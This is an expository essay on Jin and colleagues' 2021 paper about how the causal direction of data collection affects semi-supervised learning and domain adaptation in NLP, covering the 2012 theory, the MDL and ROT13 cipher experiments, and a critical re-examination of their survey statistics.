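# Causal and anticausal learning in language data: the 2021 paper by Zhijing Jin and colleagues

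## The idea before 2021: predicting effects from causes and causes from effects

In a text dataset, people may have produced the labels from the texts or the texts from the labels. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021), Zhijing Jin, Julius von Kügelgen and Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, with four colleagues, argued that this order affects when unlabelled text improves a model and when a model carries over to a new kind of text. They brought to natural language processing (NLP) an idea that Schölkopf and others had proposed for machine learning in general nine years earlier.

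In supervised machine learning, a model predicts an output, Y, from an input, X. For example, X might be an e-mail and Y whether it is spam. Labelled data consist of inputs with their correct outputs, while unlabelled data consist of inputs alone. Unlabelled data are usually far easier to obtain, because a computer can gather a million e-mails but a person has to read each one to label it. Semi-supervised learning (SSL) means training a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs. Domain adaptation (DA) means adjusting a model trained on one kind of data to work on another kind that has few or no labels.

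P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y | X) describes how likely each output is for a given input. The model has to learn P(Y | X), but unlabelled data carry information only about P(X). If the two distributions are unconnected, more unlabelled inputs won't improve the estimate of P(Y | X). Semi-supervised learning (SSL) therefore assumes that they are connected.

### Causal and anticausal learning

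Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, looked for the source of that connection in how the data were generated. They considered the simplest case, in which one variable causes the other and no hidden third factor influences both. Changing the cause can change the effect, but not the other way around. They represented the mechanism, the process that turns the cause into the effect, as the conditional distribution P(effect | cause).

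A model's input can be either the cause or the effect of what it predicts. In causal learning, the model predicts an effect from its cause, and so imitates the mechanism that produces the effect. One example from Schölkopf and colleagues is predicting from a DNA sequence where a cell will splice it. In anticausal learning, the model predicts a cause from its effect. Their example is recognizing handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention produces a hand movement, which produces an image. The label is the digit the writer intended, so the label causes the image that the program uses to predict it. Schölkopf and colleagues conceded that this may seem an unnatural way to set up a problem, but observed that it is everywhere in machine learning.

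### Independent causal mechanisms

The argument assumes the principle of independent causal mechanisms (ICM). With two variables, the principle holds that the distribution of the cause and the mechanism that produces the effect from it carry no information about each other. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, split this into a claim about influence (changing one does not change the other) and a claim about information (knowing one does not help to work out the other). They used the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of station altitudes differs between the two countries, but the distribution of temperature at a given altitude is much the same, because the same physics makes high places cold in both.

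"Independence" does not have its usual statistical meaning here. Altitude and temperature depend on each other heavily, which is why one predicts the other. The independence holds between two distributions: somebody who knew exactly how many stations stood at every height would be no closer to knowing how fast temperature falls with height. (A formal version compares the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the distributions.)

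Jin and colleagues illustrated ICM in language with one person who thinks of a question and another who answers it. If the two have never met, the process behind the questions shares nothing with the process behind the answers, and replacing either person would not affect the other. ICM is an assumption that can fail, for example when a teacher writes a question with a particular pupil in mind. It is most plausible where a mechanism of nature, as Schölkopf and colleagues put it, "does not care what we feed into it".

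### The two predictions

In causal learning, the model predicts an effect Y from its cause X, so the distribution it has to learn, P(Y | X), is the causal mechanism. Unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of P(X), but by the principle of independent causal mechanisms (ICM), P(X) contains no information about P(Y | X). The extra inputs therefore cannot improve the estimate of P(Y | X), and Schölkopf and colleagues called semi-supervised learning (SSL) "pointless" in this setting.

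In anticausal learning Y is the cause. The two independent parts are now P(Y) and the mechanism P(X | Y), and the model has to learn neither of them directly. It has to learn P(Y | X), which Bayes' rule assembles from both:

P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P(Y) / P(X), where P(X) is the sum of P(X | y) P(y) over all outputs y.

The same two parts make up P(X), so whatever we learn about P(X) from unlabelled inputs constrains those parts, and through them P(Y | X). How much this helps depends on the case. SSL practitioners had long relied on assumptions that tie a property of P(X) to a property of P(Y | X), without mentioning causes. The cluster assumption holds that inputs in the same cluster share a label, and the low-density assumption holds that the boundary between two classes runs through a region where inputs are rare.

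For domain adaptation (DA), by contrast, a model of P(Y | X) should transfer more reliably in the causal direction. Suppose the input distribution P(X) changes. In the causal direction, this gives no reason to think that the mechanism P(Y | X) has changed too, so it should still hold. Statisticians call this covariate shift. In the anticausal direction, a change in P(X) must come from a change in P(Y), in P(X | Y) or in both, which will generally alter P(Y | X) as well.

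Both predictions concern distributions, and may not hold for a model trained on finite data. Schölkopf and colleagues warned that the prediction rule may need adapting even under covariate shift. For example, a straight line can fit a curved relation well enough on training inputs between 0 and 1 but fail on new inputs between 3 and 4, although the relation has not changed. The claim that SSL is useless in the causal direction needs a similar qualification. When a model is too simple to be right everywhere, unlabelled data show where inputs are most common, and so where errors raise the average most. They can therefore help lower the average error without adding information about P(Y | X) at any particular input.

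### An example with numbers

Let the cause Y be −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let the effect X follow a normal distribution with mean 2Y and standard deviation 1. A plot of many unlabelled X values shows two humps, near −2 and +2, with a valley at 0 where the density is about a quarter of its height at the peaks. The valley is also the best decision boundary, because Y is more likely to be +1 when X is above 0 and −1 when X is below 0. A learning algorithm that assumes one hump per class can find this boundary from unlabelled data alone, and needs labels only to determine which hump belongs to which class.

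Now let +1 become 80% likely while the mechanism stays the same. If p is the probability of +1, the log-odds of +1 at an input x are 4x + log(p / (1 − p)). The boundary is where the log-odds equal zero, which is at x = 0 for p = 0.5 and at about x = −0.35 for p = 0.8. An input of −0.2 had a 31% chance of belonging to +1 before the change and has a 64% chance after it. P(Y | X) has changed because P(Y) has, and the old model now predicts the less likely label for every input between −0.35 and 0.

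Unlabelled data can fix this problem, but only with an extra assumption. Assuming the mechanism has not changed, the learner can recover p = 0.8 from the new average of X, 1.2, and then calculate the new boundary. If the mechanism might have changed too, the learner has to work out which part changed. Schölkopf and colleagues offered only "rough ideas" for doing so, under further assumptions about the noise.

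Contrast an annotator who looks at X and writes +1 whenever it exceeds a private threshold of, say, 0.7. The inputs may have the same two humps as before. X is now the cause, and nothing in its distribution points to 0.7. A million unlabelled inputs leave the threshold as uncertain as it was, while two labelled ones, a −1 at 0.5 and a +1 at 0.9, nearly pin it down. The same threshold also goes on working if the humps move or change size. (An annotator who set the threshold after looking over the inputs, so as to split them in half, would violate ICM, and then the unlabelled inputs would help.)

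### The evidence in 2012

Schölkopf and colleagues checked their argument against SSL results that other researchers had already published, without proving theorems or running new SSL experiments. They sorted the datasets by causal direction and checked whether the gains appeared where they had predicted. They classed a dataset as anticausal or confounded if at least one input feature was an effect of the output or shared a hidden cause with it, and as causal if some features were causes of the output and none were effects.

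| Collection | Anticausal or confounded | Causal | Unclear | Result of SSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 benchmark datasets, classification | 5 | 1 | 2 | Helped on most anticausal or confounded sets; no significant gain on the causal one |
| 26 UCI datasets, classification | 13 | 3 | 10 | Helped on several anticausal or confounded sets; no significant gain on the causal ones |
| 31 datasets, regression | 7 | 9 | 15 | Lower error on all 7 anticausal sets (p = 0.0156); no detectable gain on the 9 causal ones (p = 0.6523) |

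The pattern fits the hypothesis in all three rows, though the causal column has few datasets. For classification it has four: protein structure, a balance scale, a chess endgame and DNA splicing. The eight benchmarks provide the weakest comparison, because the SSL methods there did not extend the baseline methods and could use the test inputs during training. The 26 datasets from the public UCI repository allowed a cleaner test. The only SSL method tested there was self-training, in which a classifier labels the unlabelled inputs and retrains on them, so each classifier served as its own baseline.

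The regression figures look the most precise, but they need careful interpretation. With seven datasets, 0.0156 is the lowest p-value the two-sided test can return. It shows that all seven moved in the same direction, but not how far they moved. A p-value of 0.6523 on nine datasets means the test did not detect a gain, but it does not show that there was none.

Sorting the datasets is the least certain part of the analysis, and the authors called it subjective. Their *Supplementary Material for: On Causal and Anticausal Learning* gives a reason for most of the choices, and some are debatable. One regression dataset counts as anticausal because the output, birth weight, causes an input that flags low birth weight, but that link is more a matter of definition than of nature. The authors also listed one heart-disease dataset as unclear in one table and as anticausal in another. However, they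 sorted the regression datasets before they analysed the results.

Proofs came later and covered only restricted cases. In *Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2015) admitted that earlier work had been vague about the sense in which an effect's distribution contains information about the backward relation. They studied a noiseless case in which cause and effect both lie between 0 and 1 and the effect steadily increases with the cause. They expressed ICM as a lack of correlation between the slope of this function and the density of the cause. Effects then concentrate where the function is flat, which is where its inverse is steep, so their density contains information about the inverse. They proved that unlabelled effects improve the prediction of causes on average, while unlabelled causes do not improve the prediction of effects.

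In *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2024), Wu, Gong and colleagues proved a similar asymmetry for models with noise and a fixed set of parameters. In *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* (2025), Moore, Shim and colleagues still describe the 2012 claim as a conjecture that has been proved for that class of models.

### Inputs that contain both causes and effects

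Many real inputs include both causes and effects of what is being predicted. A doctor diagnosing a disease looks at risk factors such as smoking, which may cause it, and at symptoms, which it causes. In *Semi-Generative Modelling*, von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2019) considered this case when the risk factors differ between, say, two regions but the disease behaves the same way in both. Smoking affects the symptoms through the disease, so the way symptoms vary with smoking gives information about how the disease works. Because the prevalence of smoking in a region gives no such information, they modelled the disease and its symptoms for given risk factors and left out the distribution of the risk factors. In a toy dataset on lung cancer with eight labelled cases, adding 256 unlabelled ones cut the error rate from 23.2% to 20.8%. On real protein measurements, their method performed best with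 four labelled examples but worse than others with sixteen, possibly because a hidden common cause violated its assumptions.

In a 2019 follow-up, *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues also allowed risk factors to affect symptoms directly. They argued that the useful information in unlabelled data lies in P(effects | causes), which covers both of the 2012 cases. When the inputs include only effects, this distribution reduces to P(X), as in anticausal learning, and when they include only causes, the unlabelled data contain no useful information. They proposed grouping patients by how their symptoms depend on their risk factors instead of by overall resemblance.

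One algorithm built on this idea was the only method they tested that beat ordinary logistic regression on all five datasets, three artificial and two medical. With 20 labelled and 200 unlabelled patients, it raised accuracy on heart disease from 52.6% to 71.9%. On diabetes it raised accuracy from 62.6% to 65.9%, a small gain compared with the spread of six to eight points between runs. A standard SSL method that ignored causal direction did slightly better on heart disease, at 74.6%, but worse than logistic regression on diabetes. Results got worse when the researchers swapped the causes and the effects.

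Von Kügelgen and colleagues also remarked that most of the problems on which SSL had proved useful were anticausal, such as recognising handwritten digits and identifying a document's topic from its words. The 2012 authors had been less sure about text, and classed "Text", one of their eight benchmark datasets, as unclear.

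## The 2021 paper: sorting language tasks and testing the principle on text

The direction of a text dataset is often unclear only because nobody recorded how people made it. Jin and colleagues began with translation. To train a program that translates English into Spanish, developers usually pool all the matching English and Spanish sentences they can find. In some of these pairs, somebody wrote the English sentence and a translator produced the Spanish one. In others, the Spanish came first. (In a smaller number, both are translations from a third language.)

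Machine translation from English into Spanish is causal learning when the English text in a pair is the original, because the program predicts a translation from its original. It is anticausal when the Spanish text is the original, because the program predicts the original from its translation. Other researchers had already found that test scores and gains from semi-supervised learning (SSL) differ between these two kinds of pairs. Jin and colleagues proposed causal direction as the explanation.

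### Finding the direction of a task

Jin and colleagues sort each task by whether the input or the output came first, and whether people produced the other from it. One causes the other if changing it would change the other. Order in time is not enough to establish this, because a hidden third factor may have produced both. A translator who receives a different English sentence will write a different Spanish one, but correcting the Spanish afterwards leaves the English as it was.

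Jin and colleagues applied the rule to common tasks in natural language processing (NLP):

| Task | What came first → what people produced from it | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Article → summary | Causal |
| Parsing and tagging | Sentence → a linguist's annotation of its grammar | Causal |
| Information extraction | Text → the entities and relations in it | Causal |
| Data-to-text generation | Structured data → description | Causal |
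| Review sentiment | Reviewer's sentiment → review | Anticausal |
| Author attributes | Attribute of the writer → text | Anticausal |
| Translation | Original → translation, in either language | Depends on the data |
| Question answering, question generation | Question → answer, or answer → question | Depends on the data |
| Intent classification | Author's declared intent → text, or text → another person's label | Depends on the data |
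| Text style transfer | Varies | Depends on the data |

Question answering can be causal or anticausal, depending on how the dataset was made. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset from 2016, annotators read a passage of text and wrote questions that it answers. The answer came first, so predicting it from the question is anticausal. Natural Questions, a dataset from 2019, starts from queries that people typed into a search engine, and annotators supplied the answers afterwards, so predicting the answer is causal. A developer who trains one model on both datasets mixes the two directions, and Jin and colleagues observed that this happens often.

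The entry for review sentiment is harder to defend. For intent classification, the direction depends on whether the author declared the intent beforehand or somebody else inferred it from the text. The same distinction applies to sentiment. If annotators read reviews and label them as positive or negative, the text came first and the task is causal. Even when the label is the reviewer's own star rating, the rating and the review may both be effects of the reviewer's opinion. Jin and colleagues did warn that their categories describe typical cases and that users should check how each dataset was created. *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, Jin's 2024 doctoral thesis, reprinted the table unchanged but also included a later study in which sentiment data can run in either direction.

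### Comparing description lengths

The table predicts something about SSL and domain adaptation (DA) only if the principle of independent causal mechanisms (ICM) holds for language. Researchers had mostly applied ICM to physical processes, and Jin and colleagues acknowledged that it might fail for social ones. They therefore tested a formal version of it on text:

K(P_C) + K(P_E|C) ≤ K(P_E) + K(P_C|E), up to a constant.

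C is the cause and E is the effect. K is Kolmogorov complexity, here the length of the shortest computer program that computes a distribution. If the cause and the mechanism share no information, describing them separately repeats nothing. The effect and the backward relation usually do share information, so separate descriptions repeat it.

In the earlier example with two humps, a description in the causal order gives the probability of +1 and the positions of the humps once each. A description in the reverse order uses both twice, once for the distribution of X and once for how Y depends on X.

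No algorithm can compute K in general, because finding the shortest program would require knowing which shorter programs finish running. In *MDL for Causal Inference on Discrete Data*, Budhathoki and Vreeken (2017) had therefore replaced K with minimum description length (MDL), the fewest bits needed to encode a dataset. Jin and colleagues did the same for text. The substitution is common, but in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, Marx and Vreeken (2022) noted that researchers had only loosely connected practical codes to the underlying principle.

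To measure MDL, Jin and colleagues extended a method that Elena Voita and Ivan Titov had developed for classification. It works like a transmission between two people who have agreed on a type of model. Suppose the receiver already has the English originals and the sender wants to transmit the Spanish translations.

1. They split the dataset into ten blocks of growing size, which contain 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 25% and 50% of the pairs.
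2. For the first block they have no trained model, so the sender spends log₂ V bits on each token (a word or part of a word), where V is the size of the vocabulary.
3. Both train the model on the first block and use its predictions to encode the second. A text to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode the next block, and continue to the end.

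In symbols, with p_k for the model trained on the first k blocks,

MDL(y | x) = Σ length(y_i) · log₂ V − Σ log₂ p_k(block k+1 of y | block k+1 of x),

where the first sum runs over the sentences of the first block and the second over k = 1 to 9. The code is short if the model learns quickly. To encode a text on its own, Jin and colleagues replaced the translation model with GPT-2, a language model that predicts each token from the ones before it.

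If the models matched the true distributions from the start, both orders would give the same total code length, because P(c) P(e | c) and P(e) P(c | e) are the same joint probability. Any difference between the totals must come from how much data the models need before they predict well and how good their predictions eventually become.

### Six translation datasets

Jin and colleagues chose translation because its inputs and outputs are alike, whereas in classification one side is a text and the other a short list of labels. The causal arrow runs from the original to the translation, so they needed pairs with a known original. They built a corpus called CausalMT from speeches in the European Parliament (the EuroParl corpus) and articles on the news site Global Voices. EuroParl records the speaker's language, and Global Voices marks translated articles. CausalMT has six datasets, one for each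 translation direction, with 81,000 pairs each way between English and Spanish, 16,000 each way between English and French, and 15,000 each way between Spanish and French. *Original or Translated?* (Ni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) uses the same name for a dataset collected for that later study.

The table gives the code lengths in kilobits, rounded to whole numbers. The causal order encodes the original and then the translation given the original, and the reverse order starts with the translation.

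| Dataset | Original alone | Translation alone | Translation given original | Original given translation | Causal order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English→Spanish | 47 | 106 | 2034 | 2321 | **2080** | 2427 |
| Spanish→English | 113 | 56 | 3290 | 3534 | **3403** | 3590 |
| English→French | 21 | 54 | 504 | 536 | **524** | 590 |
| French→English | 54 | 22 | 705 | 681 | 759 | **703** |
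| Spanish→French | 58 | 56 | 701 | 756 | **759** | 811 |
| French→Spanish | 56 | 54 | 665 | 707 | **721** | 761 |

The causal order was shorter in five of the six datasets, as ICM predicts. Jin and colleagues knew of no reliable way to calculate statistical significance, so they relied on the general trend. The trend is weak evidence by itself, because six coin tosses would produce at least five heads 11% of the time.

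They suggested that small datasets, or confounding through shared grammar and meaning, might explain the reversal for French→English and some of the narrower differences. Size alone cannot explain the reversal, because the English→French dataset is just as small, the two Spanish–French datasets are slightly smaller, and all three came out as predicted. Confounding could explain it, but the experiment did not measure confounding.

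### Checking the published figures

The published figures allow further checks, which Jin and colleagues did not report.

The figures for texts encoded alone are implausibly small. For English→Spanish, 46.54 kilobits for 81,000 English sentences is 0.57 bits per sentence, less than the one bit needed to record a coin toss. The first block of 81 sentences should take up most of that total. If each sentence has 25 tokens and each token takes nearly 16 bits, as it would with GPT-2's standard vocabulary of about 50,000 entries, the block takes about 32 kilobits. That leaves about 15 kilobits for the other 80,900 or so sentences.

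The encoding of the Spanish text is 19 times as long when the receiver has the English as when the receiver has nothing. Extra information should not lengthen the encoding that much, since the receiver can ignore it. The figures for texts alone and for texts given their counterparts therefore cannot be on the same scale, and adding them is meaningless.

The code lengths for the texts alone contribute only 2% to 9% of each total, so the published comparison is in effect between the code lengths for the two translation directions. These alone still favour the causal order in five of six datasets, but they do not test ICM by themselves. If translated text is simply more predictable than original text, a translation will also have a shorter code given its original than the original has given its translation. By the product rule, the code lengths for each text alone would then cancel this difference,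 but only if all the figures were on the same scale.

Correcting the scale could also change the count. In all four datasets that include English, the English text alone has less than half the description length of the Spanish or French, whichever was the original, possibly because GPT-2 was trained mostly on English. Larger figures for texts alone would therefore favour putting English first regardless of the causal direction. Multiplying them by 4.3 reverses the Spanish→English result and leaves four of six. Multiplying them by 23 leaves only the two datasets whose originals are English. A single factor is a crude correction, but these values are not extreme, because raising each text's description length alone to its description length given the other text would take factors of between 9 and 59.

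A better comparison uses the two datasets for each pair of languages. Translating into Spanish might be easier than translating into English for reasons unrelated to causation, such as a better-trained model. That would make the same direction easier in both datasets. If the causal direction matters more, the easier direction should flip when the original language changes.

| Languages | Cheaper translation when the first language is the original | Cheaper translation when the second is the original | Flips? |
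|---|---|---|---|
| English and Spanish | Into Spanish | Into English | Yes |
| Spanish and French | Into French | Into Spanish | Yes |
| English and French | Into French | Into French | No |

Two of the three pairs flip, which a fixed advantage for one language cannot cause. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the direction of translation is detectable in the text. It does not show that ICM is the reason, since more predictable translations would cause the same flip.

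Another problem is that the method assumes each block is new to the translation model when the model encodes it, but Jin and colleagues used a Marian model already trained on OPUS, a large public collection of translated texts. In *The Tatoeba Translation Challenge*, Tiedemann (2020) lists both EuroParl and Global Voices among the OPUS corpora in the training data he released for such models. Jin and colleagues did not name the exact version they used, but they described a model from the software company Hugging Face with six encoder and six decoder layers. Hugging Face's documentation page *MarianMT* describes models of that design trained by Tiedemann. In *Democratizing Neural Machine Translation with OPUS-MT*, Tiedemann, Aulamo and colleagues (2022) write that the standard training procedure fetches all OPUS data for a language pair and holds back only a sample for testing.

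The model had therefore very probably seen most of the CausalMT sentences, with their translations, before the experiment began. This doesn't obviously favour either direction, because the OPUS data mix both. It also can't explain the mismatch in scale, since familiar translations should take fewer bits to encode, not more. But it undermines the measurement, because ICM predicts a difference in how much a model has to learn about each direction, and this model had done much of its learning before the measurement started.

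### The cipher experiment

Jin and colleagues also tested the prediction about SSL directly, on artificial data whose causal direction they controlled. They encrypted the English sentences from the English→Spanish dataset with ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so A becomes N. Applying ROT13 twice restores the original, so encrypting and decrypting are equally hard.

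They damaged one side to make it the effect of the other. They masked random words, shuffled part of a sentence, moved its end to the beginning, and inserted random characters or masks, each with a probability of 5%. English was the cause and damaged ciphertext the effect in one dataset, and ciphertext was the cause and damaged English the effect in the other.

Jin and colleagues trained a standard translation model in both directions on each dataset. For the SSL version, they also trained the same model as a denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore a text from a damaged copy and needs no labels. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a machine translation matches a reference translation.

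| Cause → effect | Learning | BLEU without SSL | Gain from SSL | BLEU with SSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → ciphertext | Causal | 19.20 | +1.84 | 21.04 |
| English → ciphertext | Anticausal | 7.75 | +38.02 | 45.77 |
| Ciphertext → English | Causal | 17.08 | +4.05 | 21.13 |
| Ciphertext → English | Anticausal | 7.97 | +38.01 | 45.98 |

The gains in the anticausal direction were about 9 to 21 times as large, and almost the same whether the model produced English or ciphertext. Jin and colleagues took this as support for the prediction. They also expected the anticausal models to score lower without SSL, reasoning that imitating a mechanism is easier than inverting it. With SSL, however, the anticausal models scored more than twice as high as the causal ones.

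ROT13 is symmetric, so the difference between the directions comes entirely from the added damage. That damage could favour anticausal SSL in two ways that Jin and colleagues did not discuss.

One is that autoencoder training may have prepared the model for the anticausal task. An autoencoder learns to repair damaged text, and in the anticausal direction the model has to repair damaged text as well as convert it to the other alphabet. Jin and colleagues did not specify what damage they used to train the autoencoder, but they used the same software package, Fairseq, to damage the data and to run the autoencoder. If the types of damage were similar, the gains may have been large because the training task happened to match the test. In the causal direction the input is clean, so training in repair is of little use.

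The other is that random damage in the target limits the causal score. A causal model receives a clean sentence and has to reproduce a damaged one, but nothing in the input indicates which words the researchers masked or where they inserted characters. Even a model that had learned ROT13 perfectly would lose points, and more unlabelled data could not recover them. The two causal models started two points apart but finished within 0.1 BLEU of each other, as a shared limit would produce.

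The ceiling is probably not the whole explanation. If the damage affected one word in five at random, a perfect decipherer would still score about 57, because BLEU counts matching runs of one to four words and most of the shorter runs would survive. The causal models reached only 21. All four models also did poorly on a cipher that a 26-letter lookup table solves, so it is hard to tell what limited them.

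Two changes to the design would help separate these explanations from the causal one. Researchers could train the autoencoder on a kind of damage that does not occur in the data and score the causal models against the original, undamaged text. If the anticausal gains remained much larger, neither the ceiling on the score nor the match between the tasks would plausibly explain the difference.

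## The 2021 paper: what a survey of published results showed

The cipher data were artificial, so Jin and colleagues also checked whether the same pattern holds for real language tasks. They collected other researchers' published results and compared the average gains on causal and anticausal tasks, much as Schölkopf and colleagues had done in 2012.

### How they collected the results

For semi-supervised learning (SSL), Jin and colleagues started with the relevant papers cited in Anders Søgaard's 2013 book on SSL and domain adaptation (DA) in natural language processing (NLP). According to Hirst's announcement, *New book* (2013), the book shows how unlabelled data can often improve NLP algorithms. Jin and colleagues then added SSL papers from leaderboards, which rank the best-scoring systems on a task. For DA, they searched for "domain adaptation" together with task names.

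Jin and colleagues left out papers without a comparable baseline. For semi-supervised learning (SSL), the baseline is a model trained only on the labelled data. For domain adaptation (DA), it is a model trained on the old domain and tested on the new one without adjustment. The gain is the improvement over that baseline.

The SSL survey covers nine tasks: machine translation, summarization, parsing, tagging, information extraction, review sentiment, text categories, word sense disambiguation (deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence) and chunking (dividing a sentence into phrases). The SSL methods also vary:

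- In self-training, co-training and tri-training, one, two or three models label the unlabelled inputs and learn from those labels.
- Expectation maximization alternates between estimating the missing labels and refitting the model.
- Transductive support vector machines look for a boundary between classes that runs through a region with few inputs.
- Multitask methods give the model a second task that needs no labels, such as predicting the next word or reordering a sentence.
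- Cross-view training teaches a model to predict the same thing from part of an input as from all of it.

In their abstract, Jin and colleagues refer to over 100 studies of semi-supervised learning (SSL) and 30 of domain adaptation (DA). But in their tables they count results on individual tasks, and a single study may have supplied several.

| | Causal results | Mean gain (standard deviation) | Anticausal results | Mean gain (standard deviation) | Published p-value |
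|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL | 55 | 0.04 (4.23) | 50 | 1.70 (2.05) | 0.011 |
| DA | 22 | 5.18 (6.57) | 11 | 1.26 (1.79) | 0.023 |

Both differences are in the direction that Jin and colleagues predicted: SSL gained more on anticausal tasks and DA gained more on causal ones.

### Checking the p-values

The p-values come from Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the two groups are equally spread out. It divides the difference between the averages by the standard error of that difference:

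t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m is a group's mean, s its standard deviation and n its number of results. For SSL the difference is 1.70 − 0.04 = 1.66, and the standard error is √(2.05²/50 + 4.23²/55), or about 0.64. That gives a t of about 2.6. If the two groups had the same true average, a difference at least this large would turn up about 1% of the time, which matches the published figure. The same calculation for DA gives a p-value of about 0.015 instead of 0.023, a small discrepancy that doesn't change the outcome.

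The test assumes that the results are independent, but results from one paper tend to be correlated because they usually share a method, a codebase and often a dataset. If each paper contributed three results, all to the same group, and those results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for SSL would grow by a factor of about 1.4, t would fall to 1.8 and the p-value would rise to about 0.07. The real correction could be smaller or larger. The DA comparison is more vulnerable to this problem because its 11 anticausal results could come from only a few papers.

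### How much causal direction explains

The average gain from SSL on causal tasks was 0.04 points, but this does not show that unlabelled data are useless there. The standard deviation was 4.23, so SSL improved some causal results by several points and made others worse by as much. The average is also uncertain by about 1.1 points either way, so a true average gain of one point is still possible.

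The losses are easy to reconcile with the theory, because an SSL method that assumes inputs in the same cluster share a label will hurt performance where they don't. The large gains are harder to explain if the input distribution carries no information about the labels. Some may be noise from small test sets, and others may come from hidden common causes or from models too simple to be right everywhere, an exception that already applied in 2012.

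Based on the published means and standard deviations, causal direction accounts for only about 6% of the variation among the 105 SSL results. If both groups followed bell curves, a randomly chosen anticausal result would show a larger gain than a randomly chosen causal one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Jin and colleagues suggested that a description of how people collected the data can be "surprisingly effective" for judging whether SSL or DA will work, but these figures suggest a slight advantage over guessing for a single new dataset.

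### Other differences between the two groups

Causal and anticausal tasks also differ in the kind of output they require. Most of the clearly causal tasks require a structured output, such as a parse tree, a tag for every word or a summary. Review sentiment, the only one of the nine tasks that the paper's task table lists as anticausal, requires a single label for a whole text. A model that labels its own training data can make many more mistakes in a parse tree than in a single label, so self-training might work worse on parsing regardless of causal direction.

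The possible gain also depends on the baseline. A tagger that already labels about 97% of words correctly can gain at most about three points, while a sentiment classifier that labels about 80% of reviews correctly can gain about twenty. The survey also averages gains measured in different units. Researchers usually score translation in BLEU and tagging in accuracy, and a point of BLEU is not equivalent to a point of accuracy.

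Another weak point is how the tasks were sorted into causal and anticausal. Text categories, word sense disambiguation and chunking do not appear in the task table, and the paper does not break down the results by task. Word sense disambiguation could be classed as either, because the writer had a meaning in mind before writing the word, but the label usually comes from an annotator who read the sentence afterwards. Jin and colleagues also do not mention sorting the tasks before they saw the results, which the 2012 authors had done for regression.

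Jin and colleagues acknowledged that the survey might suffer from selection bias, and that the amount of research on different tasks might exaggerate the difference. It is not obvious which way selection bias would shift the results. Researchers publish successes more readily than failures, and a system needs a high score to get onto a leaderboard. Both should inflate the gains on causal tasks too, which makes an average near zero for those tasks more striking.

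But researchers may be more willing to publish failures on some tasks than on others. Jin and colleagues cited six earlier works that reported disappointing results for SSL, and five of them have titles about tagging or parsing, which are both causal tasks. SSL may fail on these tasks, as the theory predicts. It could also be that so many groups had tried SSL on parsing that a failure was worth publishing, while failures on sentiment went unreported. The survey's results are consistent with both explanations. A better test would apply the same SSL methods to matched causal and anticausal datasets and report every result.

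### What a gain from domain adaptation measures

The domain adaptation (DA) result has another problem, which even a perfect survey would not fix. Jin and colleagues expected DA to work better in the causal direction because the mechanism should stay the same under covariate shift (a change in the inputs alone). They measured DA's success by its gain over an unadapted model. But if the mechanism has not changed, the unadapted model may already work well in the new domain, leaving less for DA to improve.

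The earlier example with two humps illustrates the difficulty, because adaptation helps there only in the anticausal direction, the reverse of the pattern in the survey. In the causal version, the annotator's fixed threshold still works after the humps change size, so a model that has learned it gains nothing from adaptation. In the anticausal version, moving the boundary to suit the new 80% share of +1 cuts the error rate from 2.28% to 1.74%.

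Other accounts of the theory emphasize robustness. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf recalled the original argument that when predicting effects from causes, robustness to covariate shift "is to be expected" and transfer is easier. In her thesis, Jin cited the 2021 paper as evidence that models that predict in the causal direction are more robust to covariate shift. Such robustness would appear as a smaller drop in performance when an unadapted model moves to a new domain, but the survey did not measure that drop.

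The best reply is that real models learn from finite data and may fit a curve only near their training inputs, as the earlier straight line did. If the curve is y = x² and the inputs range evenly from 0 to 1, the best line is y = x − 1/6. At x = 3.5 it predicts about 3.3, but the correct value is 12.25. A few labelled examples between 3 and 4 would remove most of the error. The old examples remain valid because they lie on the same curve as the new ones, so a model flexible enough to fit a curve can learn from both. In anticausal learning, the old examples may describe a relation that no longer holds, and there may be too few new ones to learn its replacement.

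This reply makes a larger gain in the causal direction possible, but the theory still doesn't predict one. Anticausal models also learn from finite data, so they need the same adjustment, plus a correction for the changed relation. Whether they gain more or less than causal models depends on how much the change has reduced their performance and how much of that loss a few labels can recover. The unadapted model is also the wrong baseline for measuring how useful the old data remain, because it has already learned from them. A better baseline would be a model trained only on the few labelled examples from the new domain.

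The prediction also depends on the type of adaptation. The survey covers supervised DA, in which the model receives some labelled examples from the new domain. Wu and colleagues analysed the unsupervised case, with m labelled examples from the old domain and n unlabelled ones from the new. They calculated how quickly the model's excess error, compared with the best possible predictor, shrinks as the data grow:

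- In causal learning with an unchanged mechanism, it shrinks in proportion to k/m, where k is the number of distinct inputs. The unlabelled examples make no difference.
- In anticausal learning where only P(Y) has changed, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n + k′/(n + m), where k′ is the number of classes. Both kinds of data help.

In the analysis by Wu and colleagues, the new data help unsupervised DA only in the anticausal direction. Jin and colleagues offered causal direction as an explanation for earlier failures of SSL and DA, and the DA failure they cited came from a 2014 study by Barbara Plank and colleagues on unsupervised adaptation of part-of-speech taggers. Tagging is a causal task, so this failure fits Wu and colleagues' analysis better than it fits a general rule that DA works better on causal tasks.

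Finally, the studies in the survey may not be cases of covariate shift. Von Kügelgen and colleagues had pointed out that when something external changes the inputs, assuming covariate shift implicitly treats every input feature as a cause of the output. Even on a causal task, the mechanism can change between domains, for example if two teams of linguists annotate the same construction differently. Labelled examples from the second team would then produce a large gain, so a large gain on a causal task could be evidence against the assumption behind the prediction.

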